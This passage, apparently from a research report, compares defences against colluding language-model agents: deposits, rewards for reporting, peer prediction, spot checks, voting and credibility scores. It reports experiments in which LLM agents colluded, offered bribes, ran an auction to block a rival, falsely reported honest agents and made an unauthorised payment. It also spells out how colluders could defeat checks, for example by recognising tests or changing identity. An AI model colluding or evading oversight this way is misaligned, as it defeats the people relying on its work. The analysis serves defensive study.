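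In a group of n colluders, the reporter therefore receives (n − 1)D. For reporting to be worthwhile, this must be at least as much as each member would earn from colluding. The hardest case is a pair that takes over all the work, since each partner earns half the profit and the reporter collects only one deposit. If the 1,000 contracts brought a profit of $1 each, every worker would have to deposit $500, although an honest worker in a pool of ten would earn only $100 from the job. Larger groups are easier to break up because each member earns less and the reporter collects more deposits. Five colluders who took over all the work would earn $200 each, and the reporter would collect four deposits, so $50 per worker would be enough.

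This minimum deposit leaves out the effort that colluders save by skipping work, although Liu and colleagues derive it from a formula that includes that saving. In the contract review, agents may well collude mainly to avoid the reading, so the deposit would have to be higher.

The researchers then let language models decide whether to collude in a simulation with ten agents, where each completed task earned 100 points. Without a deposit, all three models always colluded. At the least random setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped colluding completely with deposits of 1,000 points, while DeepSeek V3.2 needed 2,000. At more random settings, it took deposits of 3,000 to 4,000 points to eliminate nearly all collusion.

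Removing either anonymity or the reward for reporting weakened the effect. When reports were no longer anonymous, DeepSeek's collusion rate at a deposit of 1,000 rose from 63% to 85%. When agents could lose their deposits but earned nothing by reporting, GPT-5.4's rate at a deposit of 500 rose from 53% to 67%. Under the same condition, DeepSeek colluded in 53% of cases at a deposit of 4,000, more often than at lower deposits. A larger penalty should never make collusion more attractive, so the models were probably not just comparing expected gains and losses.

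The size of the effective deposits is further evidence that the models may have responded to the announcement that others could report them, regardless of the exact amounts. Liu and colleagues recommend a deposit of at least 2,000 points and say that this agrees with their formula. But for 1,000 tasks worth 100 points each, it agrees only if agents keep just 4 points of each reward as profit. If the work cost them nothing, the formula would require 50,000 points.

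The paper's other results provide little evidence about whether agents would report. The larger simulations show what happens after a report, because each scenario with reporting already included one genuine whistleblower. Liu and colleagues also claim that their method preserves 100% of normal accuracy on eight sets of questions, while two detection systems lose accuracy before they recover. This comparison seems to assume that the incentives prevent every attack. They acknowledge that their method may be less effective against agents that don't act rationally.

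Another test of the deposits and rewards used two robot arms and a small robot car, all controlled by language models. Without these incentives, one arm offered the car a share of its profit for blocking the other arm, and the car started an auction between the two arms. Once the agents knew about the incentives, they said they would not collude, and several looked for chances to report others.

### False reports and shared owners

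A reward for reporting also gives agents a reason to accuse innocent ones. Liu and colleagues therefore make the reporter put down a further deposit D, which it loses if the report proves false. The size of D doesn't affect whether false accusations are profitable, although they argue that a large enough D makes them unprofitable. An agent that falsely accuses n − 1 others gains (n − 1)D if the manager believes the report and loses D if not, so it profits on average whenever the manager believes such reports more than 1/n of the time. For an accusation against four agents, that threshold is 20%, whether the deposit is $50 or $5,000.

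Good verification is therefore essential. In their method, an agent must report the plan before the group carries it out, and the manager then watches whether the accused agents behave as predicted. This would work well in the contract pool. A worker could tell the orchestrator that it and worker 5 were about to answer 90 days for a particular contract. A trusted reader could then check that contract, so the orchestrator would need only one audit. But if the partners abandoned the plan after the report, the report would look false and the honest informer could lose its deposit.

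The rewards fail if one owner controls the whole group. Liu and colleagues assume that each agent is an independent party. If five workers belong to the same company, a report by one of them only moves the other four deposits between the company's accounts, so the company has no reason to let its agents report each other. The orchestrator can pay part of the forfeited money to someone else, but that reduces the reward for genuine informers.

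### What a penalty is to an agent that can start again

A penalty deters cheating only if whoever decides to cheat bears the loss. It is usually clear whether a person or company does, but a language-model agent can lose "points" in several senses.

A penalty applied during training changes the model itself. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" to mean a training signal that makes a behaviour more or less likely, without claiming that the model thinks about rewards. Such penalties can work well. Idowu and colleagues describe an experiment by Chica and others in which simple learning agents that set prices colluded reliably until the researchers penalised prices above the market average. As the penalty grew, collusion fell almost to zero.

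A model usually stays the same after training, so a penalty affects the agent only through its instructions and memory. An agent that doesn't know why it lost points may not change its behaviour, as happened in the pair experiments when penalties were unexplained. If its operator restores a copy from before the penalty, the copy has no memory of it. Idowu and colleagues add that a developer could replace a penalised model with one that differs by 1% and claim that it is a new agent, and that there is no accepted standard for deciding whether it is.

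When other companies own the workers, the penalty therefore has to fall on the owner, who can test an agent before sending it and replace it if it cheats. A deposit does this better than a fine or a bad record, because the owner pays before work starts and has to pay again for each new identity. But an owner that can disappear has little to lose beyond the deposit. With the $500 deposit from the earlier example, the orchestrator would still have to audit 91% of answers to deter a $5,000 bribe.

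If the contract company runs all ten workers itself, a fine would only move money between its own accounts. The company can still use audit results to retrain the model, rewrite the instructions or choose a different model.

### Paying for agreement when no answer is known

All these penalties require someone who can tell when an answer is wrong. If workers are judging whether a contract is risky, for example, the orchestrator may only be able to check each answer against the others. It could pay workers who agree and fine those who don't, but this can punish honest dissent, just as scores set by the majority can.

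Shen, Feng and colleagues (2026) accept some of that risk in *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills*. In their system, a committee checks packages of instructions and tools for language models before they are published. The auditors put down deposits and can lose money if they vote against the consensus or if later evidence overturns their vote. Accuracy remained stable when 20% to 40% of the auditors colluded, but the design assumes that honest auditors hold most of the voting power.

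Peer prediction rewards a worker only for agreement that depends on what the particular contract says. One common rule takes how often two workers agree about the same contract and subtracts how often their answers match on different contracts. The second rate shows how often they would agree without reading anything.

Suppose two careful workers each mark 20% of contracts as risky and the rest as safe, and they agree on 88% of the contracts they both read. One worker's answer on one contract matches the other's answer on a different contract 68% of the time, because both say "risky" 4% of the time and both say "safe" 64% of the time. Their score is the difference, 0.88 − 0.68 = 0.20.

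| The two workers | Agreement on the same contract | Matches on different contracts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both read carefully | 88% | 68% | 0.20 |
| One reads, the other always says "safe" | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Both always say "safe" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Both go by the supplier's initial | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

The subtraction in peer prediction prevents two workers from earning any reward by marking everything as safe. If the orchestrator rewarded plain agreement instead, two workers who did this would earn more than two careful ones.

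The last row shows why the rule still fails against colluders. The two workers have agreed to mark a contract as risky if the supplier's name begins with a letter from the first half of the alphabet, which is true of half the suppliers. Their answers vary from contract to contract and always match, so they score 0.50, more than twice as much as the careful workers. The rule rewards any shared signal, whether or not it has anything to do with risk.

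Language-model workers that are scored against each other could all rely on the same superficial signal, such as a contract's length, without agreeing to do so. If copies of one model tend to treat every long contract as risky, they will earn high scores for this shared habit. A more careful worker paired with one of these copies will earn less because the two agree less often.

### Allowing for answers from a shared model

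*Evaluating LLM-contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) addresses a version of this problem. Companies pay people online to label data, and some of them paste in a language model's answers. Two people who use the same model often agree, so ordinary peer prediction may pay them well. The paper's method obtains model-generated labels for the same items and measures how strongly the workers' answers correlate beyond what those labels explain.

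In a simplified version, the orchestrator divides the contracts into those the model marks as risky and those it marks as safe, then calculates the peer prediction score within each group. Two workers who copied the model give the same answer to every contract in a group. Their answers match 100% of the time on the same contract and 100% of the time on different contracts, so their score is zero. Careful readers sometimes disagree with the model for good reasons, and if they do so on the same contracts, they still earn a positive score.

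The method reliably identified people who made little effort in real sets of labels, though its guarantees depend on certain conditions. It is difficult to apply to a pool of AI agents because the workers are themselves language models. An honest worker that runs on the same model as the orchestrator's comparison would give mostly the same answers as that comparison and score close to zero, however carefully it read. The method also corrects only for labels that the orchestrator can obtain, so it would not expose workers who secretly based their answers on the supplier's initial.

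An orchestrator could adapt the idea by using labels from a model that sees only the contract's title and first page. Workers would then earn nothing for agreement that those parts alone could explain. This would discourage skimming, but two copies of the same model could still misread the full contract in the same way.

### Why a few spot checks can do better

If a trusted reader can judge some of the contracts, the orchestrator may not need to compare workers with each other. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, compare two ways of using such a reader, with student grading as one example. The first combines the trusted judgements with peer prediction. The second rewards a worker for matching the trusted judgement when there is a check, and rewards it unconditionally when there isn't. They prove that the second method gives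 stronger incentives with fewer trusted judgements than a large class of peer prediction mechanisms.

The workers who go by the supplier's initial show why. Suppose reading a contract costs a worker $1, and the orchestrator pays $50 times the score. Two careful workers each earn $50 × 0.20 = $10 per contract from peer prediction, or $9 after the cost of reading. Two workers who use the initial each earn $25 without reading anything.

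Now the orchestrator has a trusted reader judge a fraction a of the contracts. On those, it scores workers against the reader instead of against each other. Careful workers still earn $10, if they agree with the reader as often as they agree with one another. The initial has nothing to do with the reader's judgement, so the colluders earn nothing on checked contracts and 25(1 − a) dollars per contract overall. Careful reading pays better only when

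10 − 1 ≥ 25(1 − a),

which requires the trusted reader to check at least 64% of the contracts.

If the orchestrator drops peer prediction and pays a fixed amount for unchecked contracts, the colluders gain nothing by matching each other. Careful reading then earns an extra 10a dollars and still costs $1, so checking 10% of the contracts is enough. Peer prediction made the problem worse because it paid agents to coordinate, and the spot checks had to outweigh that payment.

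The comparison requires a trusted reader whose judgements may contain random errors but no systematic bias, as Gao and colleagues assume. A teaching assistant grading a sample of essays may come close to that. If the contract company instead uses a language model that overrates the risk of long contracts, workers will earn more by making the same mistake. The company would do better to have a lawyer judge 100 of the 1,000 contracts than to have a biased model judge all of them.

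## Spot checks compared with redundancy and reputation on cost and error

The company could instead spend the lawyer's fee on extra votes or on giving its workers a longer record. The best option depends mainly on how many workers are dishonest and how many errors the company can accept.

### The same pool under voting and spot checks

Suppose each worker in a large pool receives 50 tasks, honest workers never make mistakes, and dishonest workers choose the strategy that does the most damage. Against a vote, they always give the group's wrong answer, because they lose nothing by being outvoted. Against spot checks with permanent exclusion, they cheat on about one task in five. The formulas from the sections on voting and spot-checking then give these error rates:

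| Defence | Slowdown | f = 0.2 | f = 0.05 | f = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| Vote of three | 3 | 10.4% | 0.7% | 0.03% |
| Vote of five | 5 | 5.8% | 0.12% | 0.001% |
| Spot checks, 10% of tasks | 1.11 | 1.8% | 0.4% | 0.07% |
| Spot checks, 20% of tasks | 1.25 | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.04% |

When 20% of the workers are dishonest (f = 0.2), a vote of three takes nearly three times as much work as a 10% spot check and leaves almost six times as many errors. When 1% are dishonest, the vote leaves less than half as many errors as the spot check. The two methods are equally accurate when about 2.6% are dishonest.

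The order reverses because a wrong answer needs two colluders to win a vote of three, so errors under voting fall roughly with the square of f, while errors under spot checks fall only in proportion to f. At f = 0.01, adding two voters cuts the errors by a factor of 30, while doubling the number of spot checks only halves them. At f = 0.2, adding two voters cuts the errors by less than half.

Spot checks can still be more efficient than voting at f = 0.01. Testing workers on a quarter of their tasks gives the same 0.03% error rate as a vote of three, with a slowdown of 1.33. A much stricter error target requires voting. Spot checks would leave an error rate of 0.015% even if half of all tasks were tests, while a vote of five leaves 0.001%.

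A longer job also favours spot checks. With 500 tasks per worker, their limit at f = 0.01 falls to 0.007%, while the results for voting stay the same.

However, the slowdown of 1.11 counts only the workers' time. A review of 1,000 contracts needs about 111 tests, and someone has to work out the right answers. A trusted reader might have to read a new contract for each test. At f = 0.2, spot-checking would then cost more than a vote of three (asking two workers first) if the reader cost over 11 times as much as a worker. A lawyer could easily cost hundreds of times as much as a language model. Giving all ten workers the same 11 tests would raise the break-even point to about 110 times a worker's cost, but colluders could then compare their assignments and recognise the tests.

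### New names, weak checkers and honest mistakes

Spot checks lose much of their advantage if caught workers can return under new names or if the checker misses cheating. In the next table, tests still make up 10% of tasks, and the checker's misses are assumed to be random.

| Conditions | f = 0.2 | f = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent exclusion, perfect checker | 1.8% | 0.07% |
| Permanent exclusion, checker misses half | 3.7% | 0.15% |
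| New name after 50 tasks or when caught | 3.6% | 0.18% |
| New name after 10 tasks or when caught | 12% | 0.6% |
| New name after 50 tasks or when caught, checker misses half | 7.0% | 0.35% |
| Vote of three, for comparison | 10.4% | 0.03% |

If the checker misses cheating at random, doubling the number of tests restores the original 1.8% error rate and raises the slowdown only to 1.25. Misses that follow a pattern are much worse. If the checker always overlooks cheating on half of the contracts, and colluders know which half, they can cheat on all of them and leave a 10% error rate, which more tests of the same kind wouldn't reduce.

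New names don't affect a vote as long as each dishonest worker uses only one name at a time. If each could use two at once, dishonest workers who made up a fifth of the pool would grow to a third of it, and the error rate for a vote of three would rise from 10.4% to 26%.

Honest mistakes change the comparison even more. If nobody cheated but every worker misread one contract in ten, spot checks would leave about 10% of the answers wrong, because a test measures a worker's reliability but doesn't correct its other answers. Voting would remove nearly all of these mistakes if the wrong answers rarely matched. If wrong answers always matched and the workers' errors had a correlation of 0.5, a vote of three would still be wrong on at least 5.5% of contracts. For language-model workers, the choice between voting and spot checks may therefore depend more on how often honest workers make the same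 mistake than on the number of colluders.

### What it costs to reach one error in a million

Voting and spot checks can also be combined. If spot checks reduce wrong answers to 1.8%, a vote of three among the remaining workers reduces them to about 0.1%, with a slowdown of about 2.3. This calculation assumes that workers decide independently when to cheat. Sarmenta found that the simple combination worked well when workers caught cheating were excluded. Without exclusion, his simulations produced more errors than he had predicted, and he could not explain why.

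Credibility scores make the combination more efficient, because they tell the orchestrator how many votes each task needs. Sarmenta simulated 200 workers completing ten batches of 10,000 tasks, with 10% spot checks and 100 runs for each setting. For f = 0.2 and a target of one error in a million, he gives these slowdowns:

| Method | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Vote until one answer has a fixed number of votes | over 32 |
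| Vote until one answer has a fixed lead | about 16 |
| Votes, checks and credibility, with exclusion until the next batch | about 3 |
| The same, but caught workers return at once | about 3.5 |
| The same, with votes also counting as checks | just over 2.5 |

The figure of 32 is an extrapolation, because the votes he simulated needed at most four matching answers. It agrees with the formula, which gives 26 matching answers and about 32 answers in total. Under the other voting rule, an answer must lead by ten votes.

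Credibility saves so much work because it uses everything the orchestrator has learned about a worker. Three matching answers are enough to meet the target once workers have passed ten checks each, and two are enough after about 92. The slowdown was therefore lower in the tenth batch than in the first, and a short job would save less work.

Voting also does much better in a small pool. If the company knew that at most two of its ten workers colluded, it could keep asking workers until three answers matched. Two colluders could never win the vote, and each contract would take 3.7 answers on average. The slowdown of 32 applies to large pools, where a vote can include many more colluders than honest workers by chance.

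The simulations also assume a weak form of collusion, in which dishonest workers decide independently when to cheat. This assumption makes the combined method look safer than it is. It doesn't affect the voting figures, which are calculated on the basis that dishonest workers always cheat.

Suppose the orchestrator accepts three matching answers from workers that have each passed ten checks, and dishonest workers cheat on one task in ten. About 8% of the workers that have passed are dishonest, so all three are dishonest on about one contract in 2,000. If they decide independently, all three must also choose to cheat on the same contract, so the orchestrator accepts a wrong answer on about one contract in two million. If they follow a shared rule, such as cheating on every contract whose number ends in 7, the error rate rises to about one in 20,000, which is a hundred times higher with the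 same f, s and number of checks.

Conditional colluders would do still more damage if the orchestrator tested workers one at a time. They would pass every test and remain 20% of the pool, so they would hold all three places on 0.8% of contracts. If they could find out who else had each contract, they could get a wrong answer accepted on all of those contracts, an error rate 8,000 times the target.

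### The defences side by side

The next table compares the defences discussed so far. Their costs aren't all in the same unit, because some defences require more work from the workers and others require an auditor, extra messages or access to a model. The cost entries assume the settings from the earlier examples.

| Defence | Cost | Needs a known answer? | Needs lasting identities? | Needs an honest majority? | What defeats it |
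|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 3 times the work, or 2.3 if two workers go first | No | No | Yes | A colluding majority in one vote; shared mistakes |
| Agreement without an orchestrator | 36,090 messages per contract for ten workers | No | Fixed membership | Yes, and over two thirds if messages are unsigned | The same as voting |
| Spot checks | 1.1 times the work, plus the known answers | Yes | Yes | No | Recognisable tests; new names; one valuable cheat |
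| Credibility with votes and checks | About 3 times the work for one error in a million | Yes | Helpful but not essential | No, but a limit on f | Agreement on when to cheat; replaced models |
| Scores from a language-model judge | One judgement per answer | No, but a capable judge | Yes | No | Plausible wrong answers; trust saved up for one cheat |
| Two-stage spot-checking | Up to 5 times the work, plus the second check | Yes | Yes | No | Honest mistakes; new names |
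| Searching voting records | At least three votes on many tasks | No | Yes | Yes | Honest workers that share a model; colluders that rarely cheat |
| Comparing actions with the best joint outcome | Calculating that outcome | Yes, the best outcome | No | No | Tasks whose best outcome nobody can calculate |
| Reading messages | One reading per conversation | No | No | No | Collusion that leaves no trace in the messages |
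| Probing activations | Little computing, but access to the models | No, but labelled examples | No | No | Closed models; unfamiliar kinds of collusion |
| Audits inside a pipeline | About twice the tokens in one test | No, but access to the sources | No | No | Consistent but invented evidence; predictable audit points |
| Auditing disagreements | One judgement per disagreement | No | No | No, one right worker is enough | Mistakes that all workers share |
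| Random audit committees | 35% more running time in one test | No | Fixed membership | Yes | A colluding majority on the committee |
| Penalties | Auditing a share g/(g + L) of answers | Yes, for audited answers | Yes, or a deposit | No | A gain far larger than the possible loss |
| Rewards for reporting | Deposits, plus one check per report | Yes, to verify the report | Yes, or a deposit | No | One owner behind the whole group; false reports |
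| Peer prediction | At least two workers per task | No | No | Yes | Any shared signal, even an irrelevant one |

Reading messages, probing activations, auditing a pipeline and auditing disagreements all depend on a monitor that has access to the right messages, activations or documents and can judge them correctly. These four defences don't need a known answer, lasting identities or an honest majority.

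### Comparisons on language-model agents

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 test more than one defence on the same language-model system, but none of those discussed here includes random checks against known answers. The comparison between spot checks and the other defences therefore relies on formulas and simulations of conventional computers.

The best-performing method depended on the task, both in Ebrahimi and colleagues' tests of credibility scores and in Zhang and colleagues' tests of MiniRep.

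In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) compared five ways of acting on agents' reports about one another. They simulated social media marketing, competition between chatbots and a shared fishery, with equal numbers of good and bad agents. Some bad agents were instructed to win by any means. Others had been trained on unrelated harmful material, such as insecure code.

The simplest rule removed any agent that another agent reported. Bad agents used it to get rid of competitors. In marketing and the chatbot competition, bad agents trained on harmful material got good agents removed almost as fast as bad ones. The most robust mechanism kept a reliability score for each agent and imposed growing penalties for repeated false reports. At the same rate of removing bad agents, the best mechanism wrongly removed half as many good ones as the simplest rule. No mechanism was best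 in every setting. All of them relied on agents to report misconduct, so the results don't show how well random checks would have worked.

*MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on groups of agents that debate an answer, but did not compare defences. When three of five agents colluded, the final answer changed from right to wrong on 28.3% of the tasks the group had answered correctly without an attack. A majority vote would have failed far more often, since the colluders had a majority. The debate probably did better because a language model read the agents' reasons before choosing an answer. Only 3.26% of the honest agents that started with the right answer switched to a wrong one.

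In the same experiments, redundancy also caused harm that slowdown doesn't measure. Debate often made agents more likely to read or change files without permission than a single agent was. In one task that allowed only a change of address, an attack on the group led to an unauthorised payment, which didn't happen with a single agent. Although a vote can reject a wrong answer, such as an incorrect notice period, it can't undo a payment that one of the voters has already made.

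The closest thing to a spot check in these experiments is a honeypot task, which is bait meant to make colluders reveal themselves. *GroupGuard* (2026) combines such tasks with monitoring agents' communication and removing suspects. When colluders tried to create a false consensus, the system raised accuracy from 57.5% to 84.2% with ten agents and from 52.7% to 83.2% with 20. These figures are for the whole system, so they don't show how much the honeypots contributed.

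*Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) describes another related method, in which an agent gives unfamiliar agents challenge questions before working with them. The questions can expose an agent that lacks an advertised skill, but a colluder could answer honestly at the start and cheat later.

*DART* (2026) tested a reputation system against agents that delayed their attack. Three malicious agents worked honestly alongside 19 others until round 30, then corrupted between 60% and 100% of their work. The system isolated all three without accusing an honest agent. But these agents were easy to catch. Spot-checking 10% of tasks would have exposed even an agent that corrupted 60% of its work about 17 tasks into its attack, on average. A colluder that cheated on one task in 50 would have been a much harder test.

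Like spot checks, the audits in Wang and colleagues' experiments examined randomly chosen work, but a language-model auditor judged it without a known answer. Of the defences they tested, GuardAgent used the fewest tokens, only 8% more than the undefended system under attack, but it recovered only about a third of the performance lost to the attack.

Published results don't allow a direct comparison of these defences. In *Breaking the Secret*, Liu and colleagues compare rewards for reporting with GroupGuard and SentinelNet, but the figures for those two come from different attacks and models. A fair test would give every defence the same agents, tasks and total budget, and the budget would have to cover preparing known answers. It would also let the colluders adapt to each defence, because a strategy that is harmless under spot checks can win every close vote under redundancy.
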